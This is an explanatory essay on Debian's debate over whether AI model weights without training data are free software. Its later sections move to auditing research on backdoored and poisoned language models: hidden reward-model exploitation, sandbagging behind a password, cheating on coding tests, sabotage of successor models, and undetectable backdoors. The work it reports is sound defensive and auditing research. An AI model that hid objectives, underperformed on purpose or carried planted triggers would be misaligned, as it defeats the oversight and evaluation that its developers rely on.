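Gensyn published Open-1B's training data, but most developers of open-weight models keep theirs private. In April 2025, members of the Debian project began a formal discussion about whether a model without its training data can count as free software. Debian is a free Linux-based operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs.

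Debian decides what is free using the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require a program to come with its source code. Software that meets the guidelines goes into main, the section of the archive that makes up Debian itself, or into contrib if it depends on something that isn't free. Software that fails the guidelines but may legally be distributed goes into a section called non-free.

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed keeping a model out of main if it came without its original training data or training program, even if its licence was free. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the official record, lists eight developers who supported putting the proposal to a vote. The proposal left open whether such models could go into non-free.

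Zhou's argument turns Karpathy's comparison into a rule. In the rationale that Debian published with the proposal, he compares a model to the text editor Emacs. The compiler turns the file emacs.c into a binary, so emacs.c is the source code. He argues that training data is likewise a model's source code, because the training program turns it into the weights.

Many developers apply a different test, which comes from the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free software licence. The GPL defines a work's source code as the "preferred form" for modifying it. Under this test, a company cannot strip the spaces and meaningful names out of its code and publish the result as source. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, pointed out in the debate that the guidelines say only "source code", but added that Debian already requires the preferred form in practice.

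### Why there was no vote

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, less than three weeks after the discussion began. In a message to the project, *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared" and that people with other views hadn't had time to write rival options, so the result would have been less convincing.

Nobody knew how many packages the rule would affect. Zhou sketched a program to scan the whole archive and flag for human review every data file with more than 1,000 numbers and every file that might hold tables of weights. He also wanted to show how easily someone could tamper with a small model, because he thought people trusted published weights too readily.

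Zhou withdrew his option on the condition that it would go back on the ballot if a rival option suddenly gained enough supporters. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, therefore formally withdrew a competing draft to make an accidental vote less likely, although the draft didn't yet have enough supporters. Zhou replied to a sympathetic colleague that he had no thought of giving up.

Debian has not voted on the question since, but in August 2026 it voted on whether its contributors may use AI tools in their work. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight options, none of which defines a model's source code. Under the winning option, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", Debian neither endorses nor prohibits the tools, and contributors are responsible for whatever they submit.

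### A backgammon program with unexplained numbers

The dispute also affects software that Debian has distributed for decades. GNU Backgammon (gnubg) has been in Debian since 2001, according to *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025), a talk by one of Zhou's supporters. The program chooses its moves with a small neural network, and the package includes the network's weights.

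Debian's developers had discussed such networks before. In a 2018 message, quoted in a reply from the same year, Ian Jackson argued that a trained network's source code is its training data. Russ Allbery (2018), who maintained the gnubg package, thought that its weights were the preferred form for modification. As far as he knew, the program's authors had nothing beyond what was in the package. To change the network, they would train it further or start over, as any user could.

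In October 2024, Zacchiroli asked gnubg's developers about the source code for its weights. One of them, Philippe Michel, sent him links to both the training data and the training program, but warned that there was "no simple recipe to reproduce the current results" (quoted in Zacchiroli, 2024). But Allbery (2025) later told Debian that the weights had no source code under Zhou's definition, and he suspected that none existed anywhere.

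Zacchiroli (2025) then couldn't get the training to run, first because the program is written for Python 2, which Debian has dropped. The data also had no licence, though he and Allbery both thought copyright probably didn't apply to it. He guessed that gnubg could stay in main under Zhou's rule if somebody did a lot of work, including at least one successful rebuild.

So the factual premise of Allbery's 2018 argument was wrong, since gnubg's developers did have more than the package contained. His conclusion might still be right, because developers who want a better network may well discard the old data and start again. Matthew Vernon (2025) wondered what the preferred form would be in that case. For a game, the training program may matter more than any particular data, because a computer can always play more games. Nobody can produce more data this way for a model trained on photographs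 or books.

Debian still distributes gnubg's weights. *News for package gnubg* shows a new version entering the next Debian release in July 2026, and the package description lists "neural network weights" among the data files, along with textures and sounds.

### Data, weights or both

Soren Stoutner (2025) took the strictest position, that weights are "compiled training data" and the raw data is their source code. On this view, a model could enter main only if its weights and raw data were free and were in main, together with the program that uses the model.

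Allbery called this the simplest and most consistent rule but doubted that it was practical. He had often patched gnubg's ordinary code but never thought of changing the training data and "recompiling". Allbery (2025) pointed out that retraining might cost more than Debian wanted to spend, but that without it nobody would know whether the model had really been trained on the published data. Even retraining on the right data would often give different weights, because few developers make their training exactly repeatable. These problems make the rule much harder to enforce, but they don't show that the weights are source code.

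A reply in the same discussion gives a better reason for wanting the data. People use source code to find out how a program was built as well as to change it, and weights don't show what choices somebody made when labelling the examples. The reply's author would require the data even if the developers had deleted it. On this view, a network trained to recognise cats in copyrighted photographs may be legal, but it can't be free software, because nobody may pass on the photographs under a free licence.

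Aigars Mahinovs (2025) argued against treating raw data as the preferred form. He asked his colleagues to imagine a language model that comes with a script for downloading and preparing its training data. He thought someone who wanted different data would edit the script rather than go through gigabytes of text by hand. His draft for the ballot treated the data as an intermediate product and the information about it as the real source.

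He also asked whether data can be the preferred form if using it takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for a month. That argument is weaker than the one about the script. It shows that few people can afford to retrain a large language model, not that they would choose another method if they could, and it hardly applies to small models. Matthias Urlichs, another of Zhou's supporters, wanted to treat gnubg and the text-recognition program Tesseract differently from large language models, and someone who replied to him (2025) agreed that the distinction could be useful.

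The script argument fits how programmers work, since they normally edit the instructions for generating a file rather than the file itself. But web pages change and disappear, so the same script may collect different text next year. In the rationale, Zhou describes a model trained on replacement data as a new work that mimics the original.

In a comment under *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* on the Linux news site LWN, mb (2025) mocked people who were content with the finished model by telling them to "just use the closed source binary". Another reader, kleptog, defended the weights, replying that a binary can only be run, while weights can be the starting point for new models. He thought most people would do better to fine-tune an existing model than to build one from scratch. This exaggerates the difference, since people can patch and decompile binaries, but they don't improve a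 compiled program by training it on more examples.

To resolve the argument, Zacchiroli suggested that a model may be the first kind of software with several source codes, because some users prefer to fine-tune the weights while others prefer to retrain from the data. A reply to Mahinovs (2025) similarly accepted that some changes are undeniably possible from the weights, but said Mahinovs had pushed the point too far.

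If there are several forms, Debian still has to decide which ones a developer must publish. In *Back to basics*, another LWN discussion, pabs (2025) argued that free software should give everyone roughly the same access as the original author. Wol replied that an author who shares everything they have has done enough. Another reader, farnz, objected that under that rule a company could receive a Linux kernel from a chip maker only as a binary, pass it on and call it free, because the binary was all it had.

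### What people can change with the weights alone

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples and doesn't need the old ones. Suppose someone has the trained line-fitting model and now wants 2x+3 instead of 2x+1. They can keep both weights fixed, add a third number d to the output, and train only d on the pairs (0,3), (1,5) and (2,7). Training brings d to almost exactly 2. They can then store d separately as an adapter, or add it to b and publish a model that looks as if it had always computed 2x+3.

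Adapters for large models work in the same way, usually with the LoRA method that Program-as-Weights also uses. Take a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights:

- full table: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- adapter of rank 16: 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the table

LoRA's rank is the number of rows in its table A and columns in its table B. LoRA saves the most memory during training, when Adam's extra numbers take 134 MB for the full table but 1 MB for the adapter. But the adapter can change the table's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096, so it suits a new style or task better than a complete overhaul.

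People can also merge models that started from the same weights. If W₀ is the original and W₁ and W₂ are two fine-tuned versions, a simple merged model is

W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀).

If a weight was 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 after training on French and 0.48 after training on contracts, adding both changes to the original gives 0.51. The two changes can interfere with each other, so somebody has to test the merged model. Merging models trained separately from scratch usually fails because their neurons are in different orders. If one network's first two neurons have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another network has the same two neurons swapped, averaging gives both neurons the weights (0.5, 0.5), and they respond identically to either input.

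Editing a single fact is harder. Suppose that a layer has the weights 2 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 2 in its second, and that the activations (1, 0) stand for a certain city. The layer then outputs (2, 1), which leads the model to name the wrong mayor, while (5, 1) would lead it to the right one. Changing the first weight from 2 to 5 fixes this. Activations of (0, 1) still give (1, 2), as before. But something that partly resembles the city, with activations of (1, 1), now gives (6, 3) instead of (3, 3). In general, if W is the table of weights, k the input and v the desired output, the smallest correction is

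(v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k),

which is an adapter of rank 1. It changes the output for every input that overlaps with k, and in a real model, where features share neurons, a great many do.

A programmer who patches a binary must first find the right instruction and understand it, which can take days, but changing four bytes in one function leaves the instructions in every other function unchanged. Someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't need to know where anything is. Once they merge the adapter, though, all 16.8 million weights in the table may be slightly different, and nobody can tell from reading them what else has changed. In the LWN discussion, a reader called taladar noted that even experts struggle to correct one particular fault in a model deliberately.

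Fine-tuning is a much more powerful way to change a model than patching is to change a binary, and model developers use it themselves. This is the best technical argument for treating weights as a kind of source code.

### What takes data and a new training run

Zhou's rationale lists changes that need more than the weights, such as a new tokenizer, a longer context or a better architecture. He is mostly right that these need more than ordinary fine-tuning. A completely new tokenizer would make both token tables in Qwen3.8-27B useless. Each table has about 1.27 billion weights, and the layers between them have learned to work with text split by the old tokenizer.

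But most of these changes require a lot of suitable data, which doesn't have to be the original data. Someone who adds 1,000 tokens for a new language can train the new rows on any large collection of text in that language. A longer context may not need any training, as Qwen's settings for extending it show. The original data helps to keep the model's other abilities intact, so developers who have it have an advantage, but other people can still make the changes.

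Removing the influence of particular data is different. Suppose the line-fitting model had a fourth example, (3, 11), and its owner now demands that the developer remove it. With a straight line and training that runs until the loss stops falling, two different datasets give the same weights:

| Training examples | Trained model | Model without (3, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 11) | 3.2x + 0.2 | 2x + 1 |
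| (1, 4.6), (2, 4.2), (3, 11) | 3.2x + 0.2 | 5 − 0.4x |

Someone who has only the weights 3.2 and 0.2 can't work out what they would be without a particular example, even if they know which example to remove. Better methods of reading weights wouldn't help, because the weights don't contain the answer. A large model holds more information about its data than two numbers do, but not a complete record. Developers can fine-tune a model until it no longer repeats a text, but to be certain that the text has no influence left, they have to retrain the model without it.

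How much this matters depends on the change. In the *Back to basics* discussion, a programmer called danielthompson thought the better way to fix a model that had learned misogyny was to filter the training data and start again. He thought further training on new examples might be enough if the bias came from having too little data about some group.

| Change | What it takes |
|---|---|
| New style or task | Weights and some new examples |
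| Combining two fine-tuned versions | Both sets of weights and the original weights |
| Correcting one fact | Weights, with possible side effects |
| New tokenizer or architecture throughout | A large amount of suitable data and a long training run |
| Removing a text's influence with certainty | The original data, the training program and a new run |
| Finding out everything the model learned from | The original data |

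The table supports Zacchiroli's idea that a model can have several source codes, but they aren't equally good choices. A developer who has the data, the training program and the weights can make every change listed, while someone who has only the weights can't make the last two. Publishing all three is also the only option that gives other people the access pabs asked for.

The size of training datasets is an obstacle to retraining models in Debian. The dataset for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took up 40 GB, according to Pappacoda, while Debian's largest package is about 1 GB. He concluded that Debian can't currently retrain large language models, but noted that many useful models are much smaller. TinyStories, a collection of short texts for training small language models, is about 2 GB.

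### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and "data information". Mahinovs (2025), who suggested that Debian could simply endorse this definition, described data information as a substitute for data that the developer may not be allowed to redistribute. In that description, it covers what the data was and how the developer obtained and processed it, so that a skilled person could recreate the data and then the model. The definition itself requires slightly less detail, only enough to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

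Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition based on Debian's guidelines, thinks the OSI's new definition was unnecessary. Under his alternative, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, the software that runs the AI system must meet the original definition, and so must the training data, because it "is the source code for the AI model". The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the OSI's definition for the same reason and complained that it allows secret training data.

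A model that a hospital trains on patients' records can qualify under the OSI's definition if the hospital publishes the weights, the code and a thorough description of the records. It can't qualify under Perens's rule, because the hospital isn't allowed to publish the records themselves. His rule is easier to check, since people can see whether the data is there, while experts may disagree about whether a description is detailed enough. FOSS Force nevertheless finds the rule too general to be of much use, because it doesn't deal with data that developers can't share.

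The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, treats whether a model is free and whether using it is ethical as separate questions. It would call the hospital's model nonfree, but using the model could be ethically excusable if it does a vital job, such as diagnosing disease. Its software would have to be free, and users would have to be able to train the model further or retrain it from scratch. Calling the model nonfree seems more honest than calling it open source, and the hospital could keep using it without giving up its patients' privacy.

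Another group wrote an Open Weight Definition, which doesn't require any training data. It requires the form in which a practitioner would *use* the weights, whereas the original Open Source Definition requires the form in which a programmer would *modify* a program. Replacing "modify" with "use" avoids Debian's dispute, because someone can use weights without agreeing that they are source code.

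If Perens's rule covers training software, it would probably exclude Open-1B too, because Gensyn's report describes the RepOps library as proprietary. The backgammon network could fail both definitions. The OSI requires that a skilled person be able to build an equivalent network. That might not be possible here, because the data and training program, though public, have so little documentation that even Zacchiroli couldn't run them. Under Perens's rule, the missing licence would also be a problem, unless Perens and Allbery are right that nobody can hold copyright in the data.

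## Finding behaviour planted during training

Debian's developers want source code partly so that people can check what a program does, but reading the source isn't always enough. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a C compiler in which he had planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal. The signal was the source code of Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it added a second password that let Thompson log in as any user.

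The compiler was itself written in C, so people compiled each new version with the previous one. Thompson's binary also detected when it was compiling the compiler's own source code, and put the same additions into the new binary. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, and recompiling the compiler wouldn't remove the additions, because the altered binary would do the recompiling.

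Wheeler (2010) adds in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that lists a binary's instructions, so that it hid the extra code.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Wheeler's paper, which he first presented in 2005, describes a defence that needs a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler's binary A and its published source code s. The auditor first checks that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles s. The test then has three steps:

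1. The second compiler compiles s, which gives a binary B₁.
2. B₁ compiles s again, which gives B₂.
3. The auditor compares B₂ with A, bit for bit.

If s is the source of A, then A and B₁ follow the same rules, although their instructions differ because different compilers produced them. Given the same input, they must produce the same output. The input is s both times, so B₂ and A are identical. If A contains a backdoor that isn't in s, B₂ lacks it and the two don't match. The suspect binary never runs during these steps, so it can't interfere.

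The second compiler can be slow, and it can even have a backdoor, provided that the backdoor doesn't respond to this source code. An attacker would have to alter both compilers to escape detection. Wheeler recommends using a second compiler much older than the suspect, since it is unlikely to have been prepared for a program that didn't exist yet. The suspect compiler must be deterministic.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and further demonstrations, including ones on GCC and a maliciously corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. The source may still contain a backdoor, but people can look for that by reading it.

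### What carries over to training

The defence still works on the software that trains a model, which has ordinary source code and an ordinary compiler. It doesn't work on the weights, because training can produce different models from the same data, as it did with the cubics in the line-fitting example. An auditor who retrains a model with independent software should therefore expect a mismatch even if nobody has planted anything.

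Bit-for-bit comparison is still possible if the developer prepared for it, as Gensyn did with Open-1B. Even then, a few bad documents in the training text could go unnoticed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on about 40 times as much text as the smallest. Donaghy and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust methods that verify a training run only with some probability, since these could miss the few examples that matter.

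Thompson's backdoor, which each version of the compiler passed to the next, may also have a counterpart in machine learning. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models. A model that sabotaged this work could affect its successors, and there is no equivalent of B₂ to compare them with, so auditors have to look for planted behaviour in the finished model.

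### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise that tested how well auditors can find behaviour planted during training. A red team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams, who didn't know what it was, had to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers use in training to score a chatbot's answers. Reward models have biases, so they give high scores for some features that don't make an answer better. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the red team trained the language model to exploit known biases of this kind and not to reveal this. Between them, the auditing teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

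Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failure is weak evidence about the value of data, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise, because they know the answer once it is over.

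AI agents can repeat the same exercise as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data solved it in 13% of runs. The agent often stuck with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs at 13% each would have a 43% chance of including a success, so telling the right finding from the wrong ones was probably difficult too.

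The agents' results support the human ones on data access. Anthropic found that interpretability and semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning rather than exact wording, were key to winning. In one case, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. However, the researchers had also used this exercise to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

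The training data may also have been more helpful here than usual. Sheshadri and colleagues later used a method inspired by this exercise, training models on documents that describe a behaviour. Someone who searches such documents can find the behaviour stated directly. If a model picked up the same habit from thousands of slightly biased examples, its data might contain no such statement.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

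AuditBench gives auditors 56 more models to practise on, made by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training a model not to confess. The behaviours include constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

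None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark mainly compares querying a model with access to its weights. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Many openings of texts for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
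| Records of conversations held by another auditing program | Queries | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honest answers | Weights | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the prompts for the two best tools. Neither tool needs access to the weights of the model being tested, but both need to send it text outside the usual chat format, which many hosted products don't allow.

The text openings worked best on models that had learned from documents about their behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models when they had been given the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. The models presumably continued the openings with text similar to their training documents, so querying them partly made up for the missing data.

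Models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Access to the weights helped in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, a tool that lists the learned features active inside the model exposed it in 8, and the text openings exposed it in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The same tool listed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Shifting the activations towards honesty hindered the investigation,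 because the models then produced false confessions and the investigator followed them up.

Scores like these also depend on how readily the test models' answers reveal the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect) between how readily a test model's answers state its planted bias and how well an auditor does using queries alone. Answers from models with real planted behaviour may reveal it much less readily.

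### Models that underperform on purpose

The hidden behaviour in a dangerous model could be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Auditors received five models. Two were sandbaggers, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as using too many double negatives.

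In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could question the models and examine their activations, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. Detectors that read the activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

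The fine-tuning worked better than that score suggests. A single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, since it already had the ability. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't detect it. They warn that their sandbaggers, which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier to fix than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Even so, engineers have no comparable way to treat a suspicious binary.

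Planted behaviour is much easier to find when the model hasn't been trained to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

### Reading poisoned models without running them

In November 2026, Turing Institute researchers repeated the Breakout experiments and also tested whether a language model can audit another just by reading its weights. For *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they trained small language models with 190 million weights each, some on poisoned examples that made the model write gibberish after a certain keyword. GPT-6 Astra received the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as plain text and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

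They also tested adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights. Two were harmless and gave the model a personality, one of them gloomy and reluctant to help. Two were malicious and made it lie constantly or run a scam. In a further test, the bad adapter had a backdoor, so it misbehaved only after a keyword. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by tossing a coin:

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | By chance |
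|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, lower reasoning setting | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, higher reasoning setting | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are clearly better than guessing, and both come from small samples. The ten runs in the first row all examined the same two models, so they show that Astra could reliably tell this pair apart, but a different pair might have been harder. The third row covers only four adapters.

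The first case was easier because the two models had less in common. The researchers had trained each of them separately from the start. In the second case, they made the poisoned model by training the clean one a little further, and the differences between the two were small and spread across all the weights.

Training also left a conspicuous trace in the model poisoned throughout by changing the rows of weights for the tokenizer's special tokens, which almost never occur in normal text. In the clean model, these rows still looked like random starting values. In the game-playing networks, the weights for squares where nothing ever appeared had stayed near their starting values for the same reason.

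Astra noticed this in every run and wrongly concluded that the special tokens were the trigger. The planted gibberish was drawn from the whole token table, including the special tokens, so the trace probably came from the gibberish rather than the keyword. Planted behaviour that uses ordinary words wouldn't leave this trace. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra usually pointed to the weights for the token that ends a text and wrongly claimed that the model had learned to stop early. Astra never found a keyword or worked out what a poisoned model or a bad adapter did.

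Qwen3.8-27B, the model from the laptop example, picked the model poisoned throughout in 23 of the 28 attempts it finished. It did no better than chance on the other tasks.

These tests were easier than a real audit in one important way, because Astra had a clean model for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was bad. Someone who downloads a single file of weights usually has neither advantage. But a real auditor would be allowed to run code, and the researchers hope that programming tools would improve the results.

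### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some planted behaviour is practically impossible to find, so better tools may not be enough. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

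Their first theorem is about an auditor who can only query the model. Any classifier has a backdoored version for which no efficient method can find an input where the two give different answers. Trying every possible key doesn't count as efficient, because the running time grows too quickly as the key gets longer. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures efficiently, which much of the internet's security also depends on.

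The second theorem gives the auditor the weights, the architecture and the training data. For every efficient test, the difference

|P(alarm for a backdoored model) − P(alarm for a clean model)|

is too small to matter. A test that raises the alarm for 60% of backdoored models would also raise it for practically 60% of clean ones. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a faint pattern in random-looking data, and that the company controls the random numbers used in training.

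The second theorem covers only two simple kinds of network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad when the auditor has the weights. Nobody has proved an equivalent theorem for language models trained in the usual way.

The theorem does limit what a complete training record can prove. In these constructions, the company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, so a replay with the same random numbers would match perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Open-1B computes its random numbers from a seed, which leaves far less room for tampering than choosing every starting weight freely. A seed drawn in public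 after the code was final would be more convincing.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a large class of backdoors can't have this kind of protection, namely those that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The labels mark some inputs as triggers and the rest as normal, and the model has to learn the rule for triggers from them. An auditor with just as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well, so an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn.

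Suppose the planted behaviour appears for 95% of triggers and, by mistake, for 1% of other inputs. If a tenth of all inputs are triggers, the auditor's copy can be expected to misclassify

0.1 · 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.014,

or 1.4% of inputs. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the auditor's rose together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

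The weak point is Kaneko's assumption that the auditor has examples, for instance from an investigation after an incident. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide them. In the Turing tests, Astra had the weights but found no triggers.

### What each kind of access shows

People who check binaries rely on several methods, and most of them have a rough equivalent for models:

| The auditor has | Closest method for binaries | What it can show | What stays open |
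|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Testing | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Weights | Static analysis and debugging | Differences from a clean version, suspicious features, effects of fine-tuning | Whether anything else is hidden |
| Training data | Reading the source code | What the data could have taught | Whether the weights came from this data |
| Full training record | Reproducible build | That this data and method produced the weights | Harmful examples nobody noticed, and tampering with random numbers |

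Querying a model can prove that it has a planted behaviour, since one clear example is enough, but it can't prove that the model has none. Testing a binary has the same limitation. If a program misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of 12 lower-case letters, a tester trying a thousand strings per second would need about three million years to try all 26¹² possibilities.

For binaries, static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, often solves this problem. An engineer may find the instructions that compare the input with a stored value. If the program checks for a digital signature, the engineer can't work out which inputs would pass, but can still see the check and ask why a loan program needs one. In a trained model, the corresponding computation may be spread over many weights that also do other things. An auditor who has the weights still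 has more options, including fine-tuning, than one who has only a binary, but so far these methods have produced clues more often than explanations.

Virus scanners also look for another kind of signature, a byte pattern taken from known malware. This method works less well on weights, because two models can learn the same behaviour and store it in different numbers. It does work on exact copies of a known bad file, and on harmful code packed into a pickle file with the weights.

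A publisher's digital signature works equally well on a model file and a compiled binary, because it depends only on the bytes. It shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It wouldn't have protected the group at Bell Labs or the imaginary bank, since in both cases the people who supplied the file had planted the backdoor.
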